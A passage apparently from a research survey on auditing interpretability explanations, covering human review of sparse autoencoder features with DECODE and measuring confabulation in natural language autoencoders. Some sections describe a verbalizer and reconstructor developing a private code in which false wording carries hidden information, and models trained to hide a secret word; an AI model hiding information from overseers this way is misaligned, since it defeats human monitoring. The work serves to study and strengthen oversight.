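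For the misspelling feature, the auditor could write casual messages with perfect spelling and formal letters full of spelling mistakes. A language model can write both, and it doesn't matter much whether that model shares the explainers' bias toward topic-based explanations, because the result depends on the feature's activations. Most of the claims that Gorbett and colleagues studied can't be tested this way. Being able to run such tests is an advantage of auditing units, but an auditor who only has another model read the same examples doesn't use it.

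Someone has to suspect misspelling before running the test, and a varied set of explainers may be most useful for suggesting such possibilities. If five explainers describe informal writing and a sixth mentions misspelled words, a vote would discard the sixth description. An auditor who instead tests every description on new texts can find the right one even if only one explainer proposes it.

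## Directing human reviewers and spreading their verdicts

An expert who spends a minute on each feature can review 120 in two hours, less than 1% of an SAE with 16,384 features. DECODE, the review system from Kim and colleagues, is designed to help experts cover more features. It chooses which features the expert reads and trains a classifier on the expert's verdicts to predict verdicts for the unread features.

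### Three stages and five verdicts

In DECODE, the reviewer answers one question at a time. Stage 1 covers pairs of features with similar directions. The reviewer reads eight examples for each feature, two from each quarter of its activation range, and decides whether the pair divides a concept sensibly or arbitrarily, as the two "sta" features do. Pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.40 pass without review, though the reviewer can change this threshold.

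In stage 2, the reviewer judges whether a feature's explanations are adequate. The reviewer looks for a pattern in 20 activating examples, compares it with the phrases the three explainers agree on, and can then consult the automatic scores. Features with an average score below 0.35 skip this stage and count as badly explained.

In Stage 3, a reviewer investigates why features were badly explained. The reviewer sees a feature's examples twice, once with recurring strings marked and once with words of similar meaning marked. A visible pattern that no explainer mentioned suggests a problem with the explainers, while examples with nothing in common suggest a problem with the SAE. Every feature receives one of five verdicts.

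| Verdict | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The explanations match the pattern in the examples | Use the feature |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Retrain the SAE |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | Ask the explainer about spelling and word forms |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a topic, domain or tone | Ask the explainer about context |
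| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Discard the feature or retrain the SAE |

The explanations of a well-explained feature should also rule out texts on which the feature is inactive, but the reviewer sees only texts on which it is active. The automatic scores are the only evidence about the inactive texts. Of the three experts in the study, one disregarded the scores, another reported that they had little influence, and the third checked them but never changed a verdict because of them. A verdict of "well explained" is therefore better evidence that an explanation covers the examples than that it is narrow enough.

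### Choosing what to read next

The main classifier is a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two groups of labelled points by the widest margin. In stages 2 and 3, each feature is a point z described by 11 numbers, which summarise its scores, the explainers' consensus and its activations. In the simplest version, the boundary is flat and

g(z) = w · z + b

distance from boundary = |g(z)| / ‖w‖

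The sign of g(z) gives the verdict, and a larger distance means more confidence. The classifier learns w and b from the expert's labels and retrains as new ones come in.

DECODE starts with typical cases because, when there are few labels, the boundary is mostly guesswork and distance from it means little. The software sorts the points into 20 clusters (30 in stage 3) and proposes the most typical member of each. This method comes from *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022), which treats a point as typical if its neighbours are close. In that paper, the method did much better with few labels than methods that pick uncertain cases.

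Once the expert has labelled these, DECODE proposes the features closest to the boundary, where one more label is most likely to change the classifier's predictions. A chart shows how many predictions flip after each retraining. When few flip, the expert moves on to confident predictions that may be wrong. To find them, DECODE trains a small neural network and a random forest on the same labels, then picks out the features where the support vector machine's prediction is confident but differs from the majority's. The expert checks some of these, sets a confidence threshold and lets the classifier label everything above it.

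None of the three classifiers receives the examples or the wording of the explanations. Suppose that every explainer describes a misspelling feature as informal writing and the scores are fairly good. The feature's 11 numbers may then look the same as those of a feature that does respond to informal writing, and all three classifiers will probably pass both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when different faults produce the same numbers. An expert could still discover the problem by reading one of the affected features, but nothing in the numbers would lead the software to propose one.

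### What three experts found

Three interpretability researchers each worked through the whole SAE after a half-hour tutorial. The table shows the labels they gave by hand and the final verdicts on all 16,384 features.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels given by hand | 138 | 167 | 168 |
| Minutes | 127 | 112 | 132 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
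| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Many hand labels were intermediate, such as "needs revision", so only 88, 85 and 106 features received a final verdict by hand. The classifier supplied more than 99% of the verdicts.

The experts' results are broadly similar, with 45% to 51% of features well explained and the SAE responsible for 84% to 90% of the failures. If these results are right, better prompts for the explainers would fix only a small share of the failures.

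The SAE's share could easily be too high, because a reviewer who misses a pattern will also call the feature noisy. Kim and colleagues say that features with several meanings, and features best described by their effect on the output, may need a category of their own. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that promotes words about reputation but has no simple trigger, and it would probably count as noise here.

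The counts for the explainers' own mistakes are much less reliable. Expert 1's total of 70 for missed syntax is based on three hand-labelled features, and Expert 2's total of 1,187 is based on six.

### How accurate the verdicts were

Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with reference labels for 233 features. For each verdict c, they computed

F1 = 2 × correct uses of c / (all uses of c + features whose reference label is c)

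and averaged the five results to get the macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. Guessing at random would score about 0.2 at best. For comparison, they also let the automatic scores assign every verdict by fixed rules.

| Source of verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, hand and spread labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
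| One expert, spread labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

A single expert's session barely beats the automatic scores, but the two make very different mistakes. Automatic scoring identified only 10% of the noisy features and misclassified 58% of them as well explained, while the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%. But automatic scoring correctly identified 84% of the well-explained features and 77% of the incoherent splits, compared with 55% to 75% and 23% to 44% for the experts. Someone who wants a clean set of features for a safety analysis should prefer the experts' verdicts, even though they exclude more good features, because a noisy feature with a plausible explanation can mislead the analysis.

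The three experts' combined score of 0.62 is weak evidence of how well the method extends their judgment, because at least one of them had labelled each of the 233 features in the reference set by hand. Each expert's hand labels scored about the same alone. The other 16,151 features still depend on spread labels. Voting produced a net gain of only nine correct labels, since only 33 features had hand labels from more than one expert.

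The spread labels may be better than the figures of 0.23 to 0.29 suggest. DECODE is designed to propose ambiguous features, so hard cases are overrepresented in the reference set. But nobody has measured how good the spread labels are on ordinary features.

The reference labels also have weaknesses. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the features separately from the same on-screen evidence, and the author then read the model's reasons before deciding. They took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, and didn't see the experts' labels. Kim and colleagues describe the result as the author's interpretation of the categories, not as independent truth. An expert who disagrees with a reference label may therefore be right.

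Small differences in macro-F1 also mean little, because only 11 of the 233 features have the reference label "missed context". If an expert uses that verdict ten times and is right five times, the F1 for that verdict is 10/21. Being right six times instead of five raises it to 12/21 and raises the macro-F1 by 0.02, which is more than the gap between the lowest-scoring expert and the automatic scores.

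### Reading the evidence before the explanations

Expert 2 read the explainers' consensus before the examples. For one feature, the consensus was "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanations. In stage 3, the expert looked more closely, found phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the idea in other words, and reversed the verdict. Expert 2 reversed two more verdicts in the same way. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The other two experts formed their own view from the examples first and did not show this effect.

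Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, and they could have other causes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested for anchoring in 410 paid annotators, who assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. When annotators worked alone, their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, even when they were told that the suggestions came from an AI. The suggestions made annotators more confident but didn't save them time.

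The effect also distorts any test of the model. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when scored against the unaided labels and 0.79 when scored against the assisted labels, although its answers were the same. The overlap between GPT-4's labels and those chosen by all five annotators also rose, from 8% to 38%, when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Reviewers who have all read the same explanation may therefore agree because of it.

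These annotators were not specialists and the themes were open to interpretation, so experts might resist suggestions better. Some suggestions may also have been improvements. But human review is meant to check the explanations independently, which it can't do if they determine the verdicts. The reference labels for DECODE are less exposed to this problem because the author judged each feature before reading the model's reasons.

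The remedy is to show reviewers the evidence before the model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their writers, hides the model's output until annotators have made their own judgment. Its model still caught some examples that people had missed, including an Italian remark that something didn't look vegetarian. Reading the consensus second helped Expert 1 in a similar way. Unable to find a pattern in one feature's examples, this expert took the phrase "careful examination of records" from the consensus, checked it against the examples, found several that didn't fit, and rejected the explanations.

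Kim and colleagues recommend that review systems enforce this order. DECODE doesn't yet do so, because stage 1 displays the highest-scoring explanation above each feature's examples. A stricter system would ask the reviewer to describe the pattern, and would save that description before revealing the explanations. If it also saved the reviewer's verdicts from before and after the reveal, an auditor could count how often reviewers moved closer to the model's explanation.

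Other parts of a display can also influence reviewers. Expert 2 said that a chart of the verdicts so far prompted them to look for more missed-context features. A reviewer who looks for one kind of fault will probably find more of it.

### Planted errors

Reviewers also overlook errors, and an auditor can estimate how many by planting some. Software engineers used this method in the 1970s to estimate how many bugs were left in a program. If reviewers find s of S planted errors and n real ones, the estimated number of real errors in the material they read is

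N = n × S / s

Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 120 real ones. They catch about 80% of the planted errors, so there are probably about 150 real errors, of which they missed about 30. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could be anywhere from 69% to 91%, which puts the total number of real errors between 132 and 174.

This estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to spot. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, the 120 real errors they found are half of a total of 240, and they missed the other 120. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a chapter of a software-testing textbook, calls the assumptions "troubling" and warns against putting much confidence in the result, but says such an estimate is still better than a guess.

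The 120 must also be real errors. If 20 of them are false alarms, the estimate falls from 150 to 125. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers, measured missed mistakes and false alarms separately. The researchers planted 90 mistakes to see how many the checker would catch, and reviewed 316 of its flags on real papers to see how many were right.

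Planted errors are often too easy to spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on errors planted in psychology papers, and the first set had to be replaced because the models found them so easily. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged that 34% of a sample of planted contradictions didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. In an explanation audit, labelling a legal-contracts feature "frozen pizza" would be a useless test. Changing "misspelled words" to "informal writing" is much closer to a mistake an explainer would make.

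A planted error also has to make the explanation wrong. If an explanation is already too narrow, broadening it may correct it, and a reviewer who then accepts it will seem to have missed the planted error. The auditor should start with explanations that people have confirmed, and run a few texts through the model to check that the altered version gives wrong predictions.

Planted mistakes should be rare, because reviewers may become more suspicious if they keep meeting obvious ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) spreads 12 errors over three copies of each paper, at three levels of severity, and adds a clean copy to measure false alarms. An auditor could similarly mix a few altered explanations with many more ordinary ones, and include some that people have already confirmed.

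Omissions need particular attention. In Litvak's final test of 100 planted errors, the best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that people have similar trouble, because they must notice what is absent instead of correcting what is there. In explanations, the equivalent is a description that fits most of the examples but leaves out a second pattern or an exception.

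The auditor should therefore estimate each kind of error separately. Suppose the 50 planted errors consist of 25 wrong topics, all of which reviewers find, and 25 omissions, of which they find 15. If the 120 real errors they find are 30 wrong topics and 90 omissions, the estimate is 30 + 90 × 25/15 = 180, whereas pooling the two kinds gives 150. Litvak points out that this method can't estimate a kind of error that reviewers never catch, because the formula divides by zero. The auditor then knows that reviewers miss this kind of error but can't tell how many such errors there are.

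### Finding failures that belong together

Once reviewers have found some bad explanations, the easiest way for the auditor to look for more like them is to group explanations that have the same wording. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, did this with 722 features from two models and found only 235 distinct labels, one of which, "plural nouns", covers 101 features. Researchers noted that some of these features respond mainly in algebra or scientific writing, and that some predict words like "are" and "were". The label may be true of all 101 features, but it doesn't describe these differences.

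People wrote these labels, so they don't show how often model-written ones repeat. McCann expects explainers to do worse, because they usually see less evidence and produce equally short phrases. To find out whether a label is specific enough, McCann proposes comparing a feature f with similar features g:

discrimination = share of text pairs in which the judge prefers the text that activates f

Each pair contains one text that activates feature f but not its neighbour g, and one that activates g but not f. The judge model receives only f's explanation and rates how well it fits each text. A score near 0.5 means that the explanation doesn't distinguish f from its neighbours. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes 32 comparisons per feature, so it makes sense to run it only on groups that already look suspicious.

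Reviewers' verdicts can also reveal which words go with mistakes. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) looks for such words in the clinical text that accompanies misclassified medical images. It compares a group of errors with correctly classified images of the same class and gives each word t a score of

DS(t) = μ_err(t) − μ_ref(t)

where μ is the word's average weight in each group. The weight is higher for words that appear often in a text but are rare in the whole collection. Using the same class for both groups matters, because otherwise the method might only pick out the usual vocabulary of that class.

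The same comparison would work on explanations. Suppose reviewers reject 60 of 400 explanations, and "informal" appears in nine of the rejected ones (15%) but only seven of the other 340 (2%). The auditor can then search the whole collection for "informal" and read 30 randomly chosen results. This check is essential because, among thousands of words, a few will differ in frequency between the groups by chance.

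A group of failures is most useful when it points to a cause. Puri and colleagues traced the very low purity of some Gemma Scope feature descriptions mainly to concepts missing from the text used to generate them. For example, preprocessing had removed line breaks from that text, so the explainer could not correctly describe a feature for line breaks. Restoring the line breaks and rerunning the pipeline would fix such failures together, while correcting descriptions one at a time would leave the cause in place.

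Grouping features by the wording of their explanations won't find every cluster, because an explainer may describe similar features in different words. Grouping by the features' directions, or by the texts that activate them, may put those features in the same cluster.

Some features matter more to an audit than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure a feature's dominance on an input x as

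ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

which is its share of all the activation on that input. Across hundreds of SAEs, the features with the highest average dominance were systematically harder to interpret. An average score over all features hides this, since it counts a rarely active feature as much as one that is active almost everywhere. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features account for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. Reading those ten takes a few minutes and is probably worth doing in any audit.

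### Keeping some reviews random

Targeted review can't give an error rate for the whole collection, because the software chooses features that are typical, ambiguous or suspicious. Weighting the reviews, as in a stratified sample, can't correct for this because DECODE shows the expert only the top of a ranked list, and a feature that never reaches the top has no chance of being reviewed. The finding that 45% to 51% of features are well explained therefore depends on the classifier that spreads the expert's verdicts to other features, and its labels did poorly on the only features where anyone checked them.

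Expert 1 suggested showing reviewers a random sample of the confident predictions. An auditor can also draw the sample from all the features, so that it includes the uncertain ones. The auditor can then use prediction-powered inference to correct the classifier's total, as long as nobody trains the classifier on the sample.

Suppose an expert has time for 160 reviews and uses 60 of them on a random sample, and the classifier marks 49% of the collection as well explained. In the sample, the expert rejects nine features that the classifier passed and accepts three that it failed. The classifier's figure is therefore ten points too high, and the corrected share is 39%, with a margin of about 11 points. The expert's verdicts on the sample alone would give a margin of about 12 points, so the classifier adds little precision. The auditor can use the other 100 reviews wherever they expect clusters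 of errors.

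## Checking free-text descriptions of a model's activations

A feature's explanation is usually one phrase, so a reviewer can accept or reject it as a whole. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes several passages about a single activation, and these can mix true claims with invented ones. An auditor therefore has to check each claim separately and decide what to check it against.

### How an NLA works

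Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to explain. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe an activation. The activation itself replaces one word in the prompt, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer the activation came from. It takes only the passages as input and outputs a list of numbers that should match the original activation.

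If h is the activation, z the text and ĥ(z) the reconstruction, training minimizes

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

and the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

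Plain copies of the model produce nonsense at first because they were never trained on inputs with an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to write these guesses and the reconstructor to recover activations from them, which typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer wrote several texts for each activation and training made the texts with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty kept the writing close to the style learned from Claude.

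The reward in this procedure depends only on the distance between two lists of numbers, so nothing checks an explanation's claims against the facts. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage didn't mention. A wrong title from the right dynasty may still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right numbers, in which case training rewards it.

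One verbalizer writes every explanation in the collection, so its tendencies recur throughout. For example, Claude's guesses had bold topic headings, and the headings still appeared after training. If a verbalizer tends to invent a quotation whenever a text resembles a news article, it will do so for thousands of them. Comparing explainers is also harder than it is for features, because few auditors will train a second verbalizer to check the first. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

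### Checking one claim at a time

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, adapted a method for checking facts in long answers. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives an explanation and the source, which is the text that the target model had read when it computed the activation. The judge splits the explanation into separate claims and labels each one:

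- supported, if the source states or implies it
- contradicted, if the source is incompatible with it
- unsupported, if the source does neither.

The judge must quote the words that support or contradict a claim, so a person can check those verdicts quickly. It sets aside predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation. If S, C and U are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unsupported claims,

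assertion risk = (C + U) / (S + C + U)

A second measure, token coverage, is the share of the explanation's tokens that belong to contradicted or unsupported claims.

One source text gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that the text is about somebody's real name, but the names it gives, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, are all wrong. If the judge counted one supported claim and three contradicted ones, the assertion risk would be 75%. A reader could still learn the subject of the text from this explanation, but not the performer's real name.

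Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Assertion risk | Token coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge that read only the explanations correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the sources, such as their topic, sentiment, tense or language. Many of these questions can be answered from the gist alone, so explanations can be informative even when most of their claims are false.

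The explanations do convey some details. The team also used pairs of similar texts with opposite answers, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. Without an explanation, the judge was at chance. With explanations from NLAs that the team had trained, it gave the right answer a probability about 1.4 to 1.6 times as high on average.

An auditor who borrows this method should report contradicted and unsupported claims separately, because an unsupported claim might still be true of the activation. The auditor should also correct the judge's verdicts using a random sample of human labels. That sample should cover many explanations, because claims from the same explanation can be correlated. With ten claims in each of 200 explanations and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 claims provide about as much information as 1,050 independent ones.

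### Does confabulation rise with training?

Anthropic found that its Claude NLAs made false claims about the source at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues reran the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Their "confabulation index" correlated with the fraction of variance explained (FVE) at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90, respectively.

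The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the index also counts bad writing:

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

Here R is the assertion risk, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the start of reinforcement learning. An NLA whose writing defects doubled would have an index of 1.5 even if it confabulated no more than before. In the reruns, defects rose by 0.7 to 1.0 per explanation and ended at around 1.5, so they roughly doubled. The assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points, to about 80%, a relative increase of no more than a sixth. So most of the rise in the index probably comes from worse writing, which Anthropic also observed.

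Some disagreement remains, since the assertion risk did rise in the reruns. The studies used different target models, different judges, and different models to write the initial guesses. Anthropic counted false claims, while Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. So confabulation does seem to increase on small open models. But the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the increase, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated.

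Neither team saw the improvement one might have expected from Anthropic's finding that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. That difference should favour true claims over time.

### A reward that depends on more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to a blind spot in the reward. Many activations can fit the same explanation, and the reconstructor has to choose one answer for all of them. If every activation H has length 1 and μ(z) is the average of those that fit explanation z, the smallest possible expected error is

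2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The best possible error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do. The best possible error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer's score doesn't improve even when the explanation is true and useful.

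Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation:

x_t = a_t x + b_t ε

where x is a rescaled version of the activation, ε is random noise, and a_t and b_t set the mixture. The reconstructor has to work out what the noise was. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter, and the error falls. The verbalizer's reward is

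−½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, from −8 to 8. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" now earns about log 2, the value of halving the possibilities.

| Target model | Training | Questions answered correctly | Assertion risk | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard rerun | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
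| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard rerun | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard rerun | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA lowers the assertion risk by 9 to 17 points with almost no loss on the classification questions. Predictions of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse on two of the three models. The cause of the improvement is less certain, because ordinary differences in training can change the risk by nearly as much as the new reward does. For Qwen, the team's standard rerun had a risk nine points below that of Anthropic's released NLA. Even with the best Flow-NLA, 61% of claims are unsupported or contradicted. The reward is still computed without the source, and Lek and colleagues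 accept that it may favour unsupported wording.

### Signs that a claim is reliable

Until training improves, auditors need ways to tell which claims to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge each claim in the explanations. It judged 64% of claims about themes to be true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. The false claims were usually still related to the source text. The team therefore reads explanations for their themes, though claims about themes still need checking.

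Repetition is another sign that a claim is true. The researchers produced explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final explanation were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. But the ten explanations are not independent. Neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a habitual mistake can recur as easily as a fact. Themes probably also recur more than details do, in which case the two signs partly overlap.

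For a third check, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstructor's error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error most, deleting false but related claims raised it less, and deleting unrelated claims raised it least. This pattern holds on average but is noisy for individual texts, so the reconstructor can't reliably pick out a false claim.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims instead of deleting them. The score r is the cosine between the activation and its reconstruction, rescaled so that mismatched pairs average 0 and a perfect match is 1. For a claim c in a text z,

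grounding of c = r(z) − r(z with c changed to a false alternative)

On the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, r was 0.84, but changing a specific claim lowered it by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound on the share of claims grounded in the activation, because the reconstructor is insensitive. In a related control, a topic known to be in the activation was recovered only 28% of the time. If the main test missed real grounding equally often, the share would be about 7.5%. Paraphrasing the explanations left r largely intact, but masking their content words sharply reduced it, so the score depends mainly on the explanations' general meaning.

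Many of the missing details may never have been in the activation. Dingeto trained probes to read content from activations, and they were roughly a third as accurate for specific facts as for the gist. A verbalizer that has learned to include specific details will tend to invent them when the activation doesn't contain any.

Dingeto also found that the verbalizer and reconstructor can develop a private code, in which false wording carries real information between them. This happened in all five standard runs in small artificial worlds where every correct claim was known. When Dingeto gave the same texts to an independently trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Anthropic saw little sign of such codes in its own NLAs, where paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French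 reduced FVE only slightly. An auditor who can get a second, independently trained reconstructor can run the same test.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that probes can read chosen content from its activations. After this training, a probe on the small model Pythia-160M ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without it. The method only covers content chosen in advance, and an auditor who can't retrain the model can't use it.

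### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that more accurate reconstruction would not solve the basic problem. They imagine an explanation with two parts: that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and that it is the model choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part describes what the activation does. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

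Anthropic's experiments offer a partial reply. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references in the explanation to mouse ones, reconstructed both versions and took the difference:

Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text)

Adding a scaled version of Δ to the model's activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time. The words in the explanation were therefore connected to something that affects the model's output. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence comes from the change in behaviour. They add that a misleading description of the same activation would have had just as high a reconstruction score.

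Šekrst and Geld's objection to the reconstruction score is right, but NLAs also make it easier to run the better test they suggest, which is to edit the part of an explanation that describes the activation's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part. If it does change, the auditor can add the change, Δ, to the activation and see whether the model behaves as the edited description predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want that part kept in a separate field from the rest of the explanation, and every untested description marked as a hypothesis.

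Denamganaï proves a related point about readers. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ a rule that consistently swaps words, such as "trademark" and "copyright". If the verbalizer applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it, then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

Every reconstruction is unchanged, but the explanations now mislead readers about trademarks. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a reader will understand the explanations correctly. The proof doesn't show that real NLAs swap words like this, and good reconstruction could still accompany good explanations in practice.

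The experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that Denamganaï cites shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations almost as well when far fewer of its claims are plausible. An NLA trained from deliberately false initial guesses reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained from ordinary guesses, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%. The false guesses still tended to quote the last words of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of the information it needed. Training did remove repeated content that didn't help reconstruction. When the experimenters ended every initial guess with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. A false claim that varies with the activation is harder to remove, because it can carry information about the activation.

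Denamganaï then tested whether readers could use the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a model wrote short true accounts and up to eight rivals to each, with one or two claims changed. A judge read the NLA's explanation and chose the account that fitted it. Since a true account may stand out even without evidence, the measure compares the judge's score A with its score A₀ when it reads an explanation of a different conversation:

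gain = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For Qwen, A was 0.615 and A₀ was 0.563, a gain of 12%. The gain for Gemma was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation instead of the explanations gained nearly 100%. The explanations were much better for telling conversations apart, and Qwen scored 0.857 when the wrong answers came from other conversations.

The low gains may be only partly due to the verbalizer, because the activations themselves may have lacked much of the detail. Each explanation described one activation near the end of a conversation, and a probe on the same activation gained only 17%, or 5% after the true account was reworded.

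### Claims that are absent from the source

Checking claims against the source text has the opposite weakness, since it can count a correct claim as confabulation. Researchers use NLAs partly to find things that a model represents but never writes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this use with twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon" or "ship", without using it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. A judge that saw only the source text would probably mark many of those claims as unsupported, although they were true of the model.

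The verbalizers had been trained on the original models, before anyone added the secrets, so they couldn't have learned the words in advance, but they might have guessed them from the hints. To check, one can give the original model the same text and see whether its explanations name the word equally often. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a related comparison. It subtracts the original model's activations from the altered model's and has the NLA describe the difference, which recovers the secret word for most of the models tested.

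Some of the 76% to 93% of claims that failed Lek and colleagues' check could therefore be true of the activation. Even a contradicted claim may be partly true. If an explanation wrongly states that a text mentions a king, the model may still have been representing that king because the text concerned his dynasty. But the secret-word models were built to hide something, and a model processing ordinary web text has much less to hide. Hidden knowledge seems unlikely to explain most of the failures, although nobody has measured its share.

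An auditor can estimate that share by testing a random sample of unsupported claims on the activations. To test a claim that a model represents the moon, the auditor could train a probe on other texts that do and don't involve the moon, then apply it to the activation. A positive result would suggest that the content is present, though not that the model uses it. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a simple probe can miss information that a verbalizer can read.

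### Claims about the model's reasoning

The claims that matter most to a safety audit are often about what the model is planning or why it chose an answer. Neither Anthropic's error rates nor those of Lek and colleagues cover such claims, because they can't be checked against the source. Šekrst and Geld propose using the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound for the others, because claims about processing are harder to verify. They admit that the two rates may differ, and the figure isn't really a lower bound, since claims about reasoning could be as unreliable as invented names or closer to themes, which are right more often.

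Suppose a fifth of all claims concern the model's reasoning, and 80% of the rest are unsupported or contradicted. The share of all claims that are unsupported or contradicted is then between 64% and 84%, but the share among claims about reasoning could be anything from 0 to 100%. To narrow that range, researchers need cases in which they know why the model did something.

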